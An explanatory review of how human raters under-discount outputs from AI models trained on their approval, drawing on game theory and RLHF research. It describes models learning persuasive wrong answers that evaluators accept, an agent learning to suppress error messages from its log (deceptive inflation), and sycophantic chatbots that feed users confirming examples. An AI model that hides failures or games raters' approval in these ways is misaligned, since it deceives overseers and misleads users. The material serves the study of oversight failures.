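# Incentive neglect in human raters: how people judge outputs from AI models trained to win their approval

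## What is incentive neglect, and where does it enter the rating of AI outputs?

Incentive neglect means giving a message too much weight because one has not fully accounted for the sender's reasons for sending it. Psychologists and economists have studied it mainly between people. For example, a patient may hear a recommendation from a doctor who earns a fee for the procedure. In a well-known experiment, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if the guess was too high. Listeners usually allow for the adviser's stake, but often not enough. Incentive neglect now matters for AI because developers train language models on human judgments of their outputs. This training pushes a model towards whatever wins approval, and the next person who judges the model has to decide how far to believe it.

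*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's argument for one of two possible answers to a question about a long text. The text would take most people a quarter of an hour to read, and the argument was fluent, confidently worded and quoted from it. Raters in industry also work under time limits. Contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 sometimes had as little as three minutes for each, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A rater of Bard's successor, Gemini, had the limit cut from 30 minutes to 15 for responses of about 500 words, according to a Guardian report by Varsha Bansal reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

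The rater's task is harder than an ordinary reading test because the model learned to write from judgments much like the one the rater is about to make. If earlier raters rewarded arguments that sounded right, this argument would probably sound right whether or not it was. A rater who treats its fluency as evidence without allowing for this training is showing incentive neglect.

### One label for several findings

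"Incentive neglect" is a convenient label for findings that researchers have published under other names. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2012) study advisers with conflicts of interest. They write that people are supposed to discount biased advice once they learn of the conflict, but "discount insufficiently". Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, look at sellers who can keep quiet about a product's quality. In theory, buyers should be extremely sceptical of silence, since a seller with good news would have shared it. Earlier experiments found that buyers were not sceptical enough.

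*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) gives a cleaner example, from an experiment on political messages. Some senders had an incentive attached to their messages and others had none, and receivers rated how truthful the messages were. The ratings did not change with the incentive. Receivers did respond to other information about the sender, giving higher ratings to senders from their own political party.

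In each of these settings, the receiver focuses on what the message contains and gives too little weight to the fact that somebody chose it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines this face-value reading precisely. A sender runs a number of experiments and discloses only some of the results, and the receiver doesn't know how many were run. The receiver's "naive belief" is the conclusion that would follow if the sender had disclosed everything, so it ignores the sender's strategy. Someone who knew how the sender chose what to show would often believe less, and the difference is the warranted discount. A receiver who applies only part of this discount, or none of it, shows incentive neglect.

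The term "incentive neglect" describes a pattern in people's judgments without specifying its cause. A person can know that an adviser earns a commission and still fail to account for it in their final estimate.

### How a rating becomes part of the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main route by which human approval shapes a language model after its initial training on text. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps:

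1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. Where more than one rater judged the same output, developers combine the verdicts, for example by majority.
3. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which can then score any output, including outputs that no person has seen.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it becomes likelier to produce outputs that score well.

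Raters may also give a yes-or-no verdict or write comments (*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They usually judge whether the model is helpful, honest and harmless. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but the language model still moves towards what raters preferred.

Step 3 usually works on pairs. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, training fits the scores so that

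$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split between raters, and a large gap predicts near-agreement. The formula has no place for the rater's reasons. If a rater prefers $y_1$ because it is right, its score goes up, and if the rater prefers it because it merely sounds right, its score goes up by just as much.

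The rater is a receiver from step 1 onwards, but the sender has a stake only once the process repeats. The first outputs can come from a model that has learned nothing from ratings, while later outputs come from a model that earlier ratings have already changed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic retrained their models in such rounds and gave crowdworkers new versions to compare. When asked where the word "gaol" comes from, their trained model gave a confident answer with subtle mistakes that most readers would probably miss without a reference book. The researchers warned that once errors are that subtle, raters stop penalizing them properly and "the model's incentives may no longer be aligned".

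People still do a lot of this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the task. Leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describe people reading ChatGPT users' prompts for the same general purpose.

Not every rating trains a model, though. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google as saying that its raters' feedback measures how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Ratings used only for measurement don't directly shape the outputs, but they would do so indirectly if a developer released whichever version scored best. In other pipelines a language model ranks the outputs, so a human rater's neglect can't directly affect the ranking.

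### Three rewards that can come apart

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. Each is a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number.

- The oracle reward, $R^*$, is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.
- The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating that people actually give, typically one person working against the clock. People overlook subtle errors, and they approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
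- The proxy reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the cheap automatic stand-in for human ratings that training maximizes. In most pipelines it is the reward model.

Their programming task illustrates the difference. A program earned $R^*$ if it passed every test in a set that averaged 34 tests per problem. The human reward was an evaluator's verdict after up to ten minutes. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues defined the proxy as passing the two simplest tests in the set. Evaluators' verdicts correlated with the proxy at 0.59, nearly as strongly as with one another (0.63) and more strongly than with $R^*$ (0.49).

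A model can exploit either gap. Where $R^{\text{train}}$ departs from $R^{\text{human}}$, the result tends to look bad to people. One summarizing model, trained to maximize an automatic measure of word overlap, wrote barely readable summaries. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored samples from their own models above the work of professional writers, and they suspected that the models had overfitted to the reward model. People can reject such outputs when they see them. Inspection does not help much where $R^{\text{human}}$ departs from $R^*$, because the person inspecting the output is the one who makes the mistake. Incentive neglect belongs to this second gap, along with every other reason a rater might approve a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to copy the approval.

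### A sender without intentions

A language model can be treated as a sender with a stake in the rating even if it doesn't want anything. Raters catch some of a model's wrong answers and score them low, but they miss others and score them as highly as correct ones. Training makes the first kind rarer and does nothing to discourage the second, so the wrong answers that remain are increasingly the ones raters miss. A calculating sender would produce the same pattern. Wen and colleagues found evidence of it, in that their evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often after RLHF than before. What a rater should infer from an output depends on how outputs relate to the facts, whether that relationship comes from intent or from training.

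The comparison with human advisers is imperfect. A seller who hides a defect knows about it, while a model may produce a persuasive error without internally registering that it is an error. The model's stake is also less clear-cut than a commission, because raters catch many mistakes and their approval therefore partly rewards being right. How far the model's "interest" diverges from the rater's will vary from task to task.

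Raters may also lose some of the cues they use to judge human experts. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the case where the model knows more about the task than the rater. People can judge how trustworthy a human expert is from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, even without expertise of their own, and AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. The same cues may not work for models trained for approval, because if raters reward crisp, confident prose, a model will learn to write it for both right and wrong answers.

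### Four kinds of model

How much suspicion an output deserves depends on what shaped it, and four cases are easy to confuse.

A model trained on paid raters' judgments learns what satisfies people who follow a developer's instructions and often work under time pressure. Examples include OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, and Anthropic's 2022 models.

Some models are trained on thumbs-up ratings from users, who rate for their own reasons. Nobody trains these users or checks their ratings against known answers, and they may reward outputs that agree with them. A similar method uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users submit a prompt, see outputs from two models and pick the better one. Wen and colleagues used such votes for one of their reward models, and they note that such feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute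 on it. Another model, trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, drifted towards long answers of lower quality.

A model explicitly trained to persuade is rewarded for changing the receiver's mind, so accuracy counts only if it helps to convince. Of the four, this case is closest to the adviser paid on commission.

Finally, anyone can prompt an ordinary model to persuade. The prompt sets the goal for that conversation, and the model hasn't been trained for it, though it may well have picked up persuasive habits from earlier RLHF. In an earlier study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy), researchers told a model to deceive people to test whether it could mislead them. Wen and colleagues object to treating such results as evidence about ordinary training, where nobody asks for deception. Their experiment gives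 the objection some support, because a detection method that worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on theirs.

### What raters hear about the model

Developers' instructions to raters mostly describe what a good output looks like. Coyne compares several. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and selected raters partly for agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Google DeepMind asked whether outputs broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Coyne complains that instructions like OpenAI's leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Futurism reports that leaked guidelines from the data-labelling company Surge AI, last updated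 in July 2024, cover topics such as medical advice and hate speech.

The public passages of these instructions don't mention that earlier ratings have shaped the model's way of arguing. Under one InstructGPT rule, raters in borderline cases were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That is a sensible test of usefulness, but it also invites raters to imagine that the output comes from someone on their side.

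There is little evidence about what raters are told. Much of what is known about recent guidelines comes from leaks, and raters may learn more informally, since both OpenAI and Anthropic discussed hard cases with them in chat channels. Experimenters sometimes withhold information on purpose. Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, to keep the comparison fair. Evaluators in that position cannot apply a different discount to each model, so if they discount too little, the cause may be missing information as much as poor reasoning.

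### Discounting too little and discounting too much

Suppose a rater who takes a convincing answer at face value would be 90% sure it is correct, while someone who knew how training had shaped the model would be 70% sure. A rater who ends up 85% sure has discounted too little. Over many outputs, that error raises the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. A rater who ends up 40% sure has discounted too much and will reject many correct answers.

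Both errors feed back into training. Raters who make too little allowance for the model's incentive to win approval reward persuasive mistakes, while those who distrust any well-argued answer penalize good arguments as well as bad ones. A model trained on the distrustful raters' scores could learn to explain itself less well. Even a trustworthy sender can't be relied on to make up for a listener's distrust. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) studied people whose incentives matched those of a wary decision-maker. Most communicated badly, many of them in a way that would have suited a trusting listener, and they did better when prompted to think about how the listener would respond.

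A rater who becomes more suspicious of every answer can also seem to have better judgment. Someone who accepts fewer answers will accept fewer wrong ones, so their false positive rate will fall even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

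## How much should a rater discount a model trained for approval?

The right discount depends on how training has changed the link between looking right and being right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half right. The rater can't check the answers properly and goes by whether they look convincing. Before training on ratings, 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones look convincing. That makes 400 convincing correct answers and 150 convincing wrong ones, so 73% of the convincing answers are correct.

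The developer then trains the model on raters' approval. It still gets half the questions right, but now 95% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones look convincing. The rater meets 475 convincing correct answers and 425 convincing wrong ones, so a convincing answer is correct only 53% of the time. These are illustrative figures, and Bayes' rule gives the same results in one line:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{convincing})=\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})+P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

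| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that look convincing | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that look convincing | 30% | 85% |
| All answers that look convincing | 55% | 90% |
| Convincing answers that are correct | 73% | 53% |
| Unconvincing answers that are correct | 22% | 25% |

The warranted discount is the drop from 73% to 53%, or 19.9 points before rounding. A rater who still says 73% has neglected the change entirely. A rater who says 65% has dropped 7.7 points, about 39% of the warranted discount.

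If raters approve whatever looks convincing, approval rises from 55% to 90% while the share of correct answers stays at 50%. A developer who tracked only approval would think the model had improved a lot.

The rater who applies the right discount and says 53% still can't tell the 475 correct answers from the 425 wrong ones. If raters accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong, this rater accepts every convincing answer, just as the 73% rater does, and both have a false positive rate of 85%. Their verdicts differ only under a stricter standard. If raters should accept only answers that are at least 60% likely to be correct, the 53% rater rejects all 900 convincing answers and the other two still accept them.

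The discount also depends on whether training made the model more accurate. Suppose training had raised the share of correct answers to 70% and made every answer more convincing. A convincing answer would then be correct 72% of the time, and the rater who still said 73% would be off by only one percentage point. Approval-trained models often improve, so a rater can't work out the discount just from knowing that a model was trained for approval.

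What the rater needs is an estimate of how the sender's messages vary with the facts. Barnett and Griffiths (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write this down for human listeners. Their "pragmatic" listener hears an utterance $u$ and updates beliefs about the world $w$ by

$$P_L(w\mid u)\propto P_S(u\mid w)\,P(w),$$

where $P_S(u\mid w)$ is the chance that this particular speaker would say $u$ if $w$ were true. A "literal" listener skips the speaker and takes the evidence at face value. For a rater, the speaker term is the pair of figures 95% and 85%, and in practice nobody hands those figures to the rater.

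### General suspicion cancels in a comparison

When a rater compares two outputs, even strong suspicion of the model may change nothing. Suppose a rater's estimate of an answer's quality is

$$v(y)=c(y)+w\,f(y)-d,$$

where $c(y)$ is whatever the rater managed to verify, $f(y)$ measures persuasive features such as fluency and a confident tone, $w$ is the weight the rater gives those features, and $d$ is a general discount because the model learned to please people. The rater's choice between two answers depends on the difference:

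$$v(y_1)-v(y_2)=c(y_1)-c(y_2)+w\,\big(f(y_1)-f(y_2)\big).$$

The discount $d$ has cancelled out. A rater could distrust the model completely (a huge $d$) and still produce the same training data as a rater who trusted it. Scores for single answers have much the same problem. If the rater marks every answer down by the same amount, the reward model learns lower scores, but the same output still scores best.

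The weight $w$ does not drop out. In the example, the odds of being correct were 9.3 times as high for a convincing answer as for an unconvincing one before training, and 3.4 times as high afterwards. A rater should therefore give convincingness much less weight than before, but still some. Even a perfectly informed rater would usually prefer the convincing answer (53% against 25%), so training would still reward convincingness, but more weakly.

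A general discount could matter if the two outputs came from differently trained models, because the rater should then mark one down more than the other. But the rater would have to know which model produced which output.

### What game theory predicts

Economists have studied a related problem since the 1980s, with senders who choose their messages deliberately. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who want somewhat different things. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the message proves nothing, so economists call it cheap talk. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side could gain by changing alone), the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

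Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an accurate estimate, and the sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 is indifferent between the messages, because the estimate this sender wants, 0.4, is equally far from both. A finer set of messages could not be an equilibrium, because senders near each boundary would overstate quality.

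Sobel and Crawford show that messages can carry more information when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but the messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed. A model trained for approval falls somewhere between these extremes, because raters catch many errors.

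In this theory, the receiver is not misled on average. Someone who hears "above 0.3" knows how the sender chose those words and estimates accordingly, so the conflict of interest reduces how much the receiver learns but does not bias the estimate. Likewise, the 53% rater learned little from the convincing answer but drew the right conclusion from it.

Other models deal with facts that the sender can prove but may prefer to leave out. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes the classic argument that silence should count as bad news. Suppose sellers have products graded 1 to 5, and buyers can't tell silent sellers apart. A seller with a 5 gains by disclosing it. The remaining silent sellers then have a 4 at best, so those with a 4 gain by disclosing too, and so on down until only the worst have nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. It works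 if disclosure costs little, buyers can verify what is disclosed, and they draw the right conclusion from silence. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment only partly drew that conclusion.

Senders can also be vague without lying. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives the example of a college ranked tenth that calls itself a "top 10" college. In the paper's model, a sender whose quality is 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 reports a quality "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver guesses 2, because a better sender would have named a higher minimum, while a naive receiver guesses the midpoint, 3.5. A coding assistant could similarly list the tests its program passed and leave out the ones it never ran.

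The best-known formal model of partial neglect is cursed equilibrium, from Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. A cursed player knows how often other people take each action but underestimates how far the action depends on what they know. If $t$ is the sender's private information and $a$ is the sender's action, the receiver's belief is

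$$\hat p(t\mid a)=(1-\chi)\,p(t\mid a)+\chi\,p(t).$$

With $\chi=0$ the receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, and with $\chi=1$ the receiver learns nothing from the action. Eyster and Rabin give the example of a used car priced at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price. A cursed buyer still believes the car is good with probability $\chi/2$ and so values it at $1,500\chi$ dollars, which means that anyone with $\chi$ above two thirds buys a worthless car.

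The same mistake lets people hide unfavourable information by staying silent. In another of their examples, a politician can truthfully reveal how old they were when they last did something unseemly, or refuse to comment. The age is scaled from 0 to 1, and politicians want voters to think it is low. Fully rational voters assume the worst about anyone who refuses, so everyone reveals. If voters are cursed, politicians reveal only when the age is below $1/(1+\chi)$. At $\chi=0.5$, the third of politicians with the highest ages stay silent, and voters think the average age in this group is 0.67 when it is really 0.83.

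This formula fits some rater errors and not others. A rater who doesn't notice that an answer leaves out an obvious check is treating silence as uninformative, much as a cursed voter does. But cursedness cannot produce the 73% rater. Before reading, the chance that an answer is correct is 50%, and the right belief after reading a convincing one is 53%, so any value of $\chi$ gives something between the two. A cursed rater makes too little of a convincing answer, while the 73% rater makes too much of it by relying on an out-of-date idea of what convincingness indicates. To describe the second error, one can keep the shape of the formula and replace the prior with the face-value belief:

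$$\text{belief}=(1-\lambda)\times 53\%+\lambda\times 73\%.$$

The rater who says 65% has $\lambda\approx0.61$.

The original theory also combines two assumptions that are hard to reconcile, as Cohen and Li (2026) point out in *Cursed Rationalizability*. It assumes that players have learned exactly how others behave on average, yet have not noticed a mistake that keeps costing them money. Cohen and Li keep the mistake but no longer require players' expectations about one another to be correct. They also cite an experiment by Nagel and colleagues (2025) in which people bid against computer players that copied their own past bids. The results count against the idea that cursed players literally hold false beliefs about how others act. Cohen and Li instead treat cursedness as an error of inference.

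A variant, *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), restricts the neglect to hypothetical events and lets people draw inferences from what they have observed. On that view, a rater who sees a real answer should do better than a bidder who has to imagine winning. But to allow for the model's training, the rater also has to imagine how the answer would have read if it had been wrong.

### When the rater's belief becomes the training signal

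In RLHF the rater's judgment does more than respond to the sender, since it also determines what the sender becomes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this for an AI agent whose rater sees only part of what it does. Their set-up has four pieces:

- $s$ is the full course of events, including anything the rater can't see.
- $O(s)$ is what the rater sees when $s$ happens. Lang and colleagues write $o$ for any such observation.
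- $G(s)$ is the real value of those events by the rater's own standards.
- $B(s\mid o)$ is the rater's belief, meaning the probability the rater gives to each course of events after seeing $o$.

The rater values an observation at the average of $G$ under this belief, and compares two observations by

$$P(o_1 \text{ preferred to } o_2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s B(s\mid o_1)G(s)-\sum_s B(s\mid o_2)G(s)\Big]\Big),$$

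where $\beta$ sets how consistently the rater picks the better-looking option. Constants cancel here just as $d$ did above.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore learns how good each course of events looks:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

Training then searches for the policy $\pi$ (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the average of this quantity, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(s)]$. The developer wanted the policy that maximizes $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[G(s)]$. In Wen and colleagues' terms, $J$ averages the oracle reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ averages something close to the human reward.

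The belief $B(s\mid o)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so the rater interprets a given observation the same way whichever policy produced it. The rater therefore gets no more suspicious as training pushes the policy towards whatever looks good. The 73% rater is one example. $B$ could come from flawless Bayesian reasoning about all the policies the rater considers possible, and it would still not adjust to the particular policy that training produces.

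Lang and colleagues then sort the possible damage. A rater overestimates a course of events by $E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ and underestimates it by $E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Bars denote averages over what a policy does. Compared with a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the rater overestimates it by more.
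- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$. It gives the rater a fairer picture at the expense of the work. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole one-hour meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to fail if each course of events always produces the same observation (Theorem 4.5). Let $\pi^*$ be truly optimal but not optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not truly optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

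The proof is short. For any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals the gap between appearance and reality:

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is really worse, its gap is larger. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0,$$

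so at least one bracket is positive. If the first is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is, it shows overjustification.

The definitions don't refer to intent. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the damage is or how often it happens, and it applies only when the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. Lang and colleagues give an example where the rater overestimates the best-looking policy, but it is still the right one.

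### The hidden error message

Their main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It has installed some graphics drivers and could next install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can stop there, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, which is all the rater sees.

Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. A successful installation brings the total to 11, whichever command the agent used. A failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. A hidden failure brings it to $-4-r$, where $r$ is how much the rater minds the concealment.

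If the log mentions the drivers and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure. The rater gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_{\text{hide}}$ and so values the log at

$$(1-p_{\text{hide}})\cdot 1+p_{\text{hide}}\,(-4-r)=1-p_{\text{hide}}(5+r).$$

A visible failure looks like −4. Hiding it therefore looks better whenever $1-p_{\text{hide}}(5+r)>-4$, which means

$$p_{\text{hide}}<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

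With $r=1$ the threshold is 83%, so training still teaches the agent to hide errors even if the rater is fairly suspicious and thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. If the rater minds concealment more, say $r=5$, the threshold falls to 50%.

The table shows the results for each option when $r=1$, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas. Bold marks the best option in each column for a given chance of success.

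| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.5$ | Value to the rater, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Installs, logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Installs, hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Installs, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
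| 10% | Installs, hides errors | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of working, the more suspicious rater gets the right behaviour, while the less suspicious one gets deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues simulated a rater who followed their choice formula, and the agent switched from hiding to honest logging at exactly the predicted threshold.

### Too much scepticism distorts training as well

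The bottom half of the table is less encouraging. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop. But a rater with $p_{\text{hide}}=0.9$ who reads the log of an agent that stopped will think it probably covered up a failure. The result is overjustification, in which the agent learns to attempt an installation that will very likely fail, with full logging, because the rater judges a visible failure more favorably than silence, even when the agent has nothing to hide.

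No value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ teaches the agent to stop. When success is unlikely but possible, hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one earns visible credit. A lower $p_{\text{hide}}$ leads to hidden errors, and a higher one leads to pointless honest attempts.

A second example gives the same result when success, rather than failure, is silent. The agent has installed the programming language Python and should now install an add-on called NumPy, which by default logs nothing when it succeeds. With even odds of success and a small penalty for clutter in the log, the right choice is the default installation. A rater who is 90% confident that silence means success teaches the agent to skip the installation, because the rater will probably assume it worked. A rater who is 10% confident teaches the agent to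 fill the log with unwanted proof of success. No fixed belief leads to the default installation, because that installation sometimes visibly fails and otherwise looks the same as doing nothing.

By analogy, a rater who distrusts any unexplained answer might teach a chatbot to pad its answers with justification. This is a guess based on a model of log files, and Lang and colleagues didn't test human raters. They acknowledge that real people don't compute expected values over every possible course of events, and they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

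### What a perfectly informed rater would do

The problem in these examples comes from holding $B$ fixed while the policy changes. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues let the belief depend on the policy, writing it $B^\pi(s\mid o)$, and assume that the rater knows $\pi$ exactly and reasons perfectly. Then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)$, so training optimizes the right objective.

The CUDA example shows why. If the rater knows that the agent always stops, a silent log means it stopped, so $p_{\text{hide}}=0$ and the log is worth 1. If the rater knows that the agent hides its errors, the same log means a hidden failure, so $p_{\text{hide}}=1$ and the log is worth −5. On average, the rater now scores each policy at its true value, so stopping scores higher when success is unlikely. The general proof works the same way, because averaging a correct posterior over everything the rater might see gives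 the true average.

In principle, then, raters should adjust their discount as the policy changes. This assumes that they know the policy, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. A rater who knew the policy that well could give correct feedback without looking at the log, by working out how well the policy does on average. Repeated training makes the right discount even harder to set, because a reward model learns from ratings of one version of the language model and then scores later versions. Even a well-judged discount could be out of date before training ends. Lang and colleagues also suggest building the rater's belief into reward learning, which moves some of the burden from the rater to the developer.

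### When the evidence follows the listener's own guess

Some models adapt to what each listener already thinks, which can make even a careful reasoner confident without teaching them anything. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who has seen some data $d_0$ and tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, $h^*$. An unbiased chatbot would ignore $h^*$ and supply new examples from the real world, and with enough of them the user would approach the truth. An agreeable chatbot instead picks examples that would be typical if $h^*$ were true, so it draws the new example $d_1$ from $p(d\mid h^*)$.

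The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as if $d_1$ were independent evidence:

$$p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\propto p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0).$$

If users' stated hypotheses occur in proportion to their beliefs, then averaging over hypotheses and examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big]=p(h\mid d_0).$$

Across many users, the conversation doesn't bring beliefs closer to the truth, but each user becomes more certain of $h^*$ after seeing repeated examples drawn from it. Neither result requires wishful thinking or confirmation bias.

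A user who knew how the chatbot picked its examples would know it would have picked the same ones whether or not $h^*$ was true. The examples would then be no evidence about $h^*$, and the right discount would remove all the confidence they had added. The trained model in the opening example comes close to this, since 95% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones look convincing.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and got more triples from an AI agent over three rounds. The rule was "three even numbers", but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and a triple like 8-10-12 seems to confirm it. When the agent showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the triples, 5.9% found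 it, close to the 8.4% who found it when the agent was told to confirm their guesses.

Confidence moved in the opposite direction, rising by 5.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale with the unmodified chatbot and falling by 56.8 with random triples. More people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), so the confidence figures are less reliable, though the difference in confidence is very large.

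The puzzle took about five minutes and had low stakes. Batista and Griffiths also list training on human ratings as only one possible reason why the chatbot favoured confirming examples. The experiment didn't vary what participants knew about how the agent chose its triples, so it shows how far selected evidence can mislead people, but not whether they would have discounted it properly if they had known about the selection.

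## How far do people discount advice from someone with a stake in it?

Experiments with human advisers can measure the discount directly, because the researchers decide how the adviser earns money and know the right answer. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran a coin-jar experiment and concluded that people generally discount biased advice less than they should, even after the adviser honestly discloses the stake. They also found that disclosure can make the advice worse.

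Cain describes the procedure in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates, who acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers took turns examining a jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each estimator read one adviser's suggested value and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while an experimenter carried it across the room. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

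Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess of the jar's value and got nothing if they were more than $5 out. One group of advisers earned money on the same terms. Advisers in the other two groups earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of those two groups, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money. All the advisers privately wrote down their own best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far the advice departed from what the adviser believed.

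| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

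Advisers with a conflict of interest gave advice $3.32 above their private guesses when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 above when the estimator did. They may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount their advice, or because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair.

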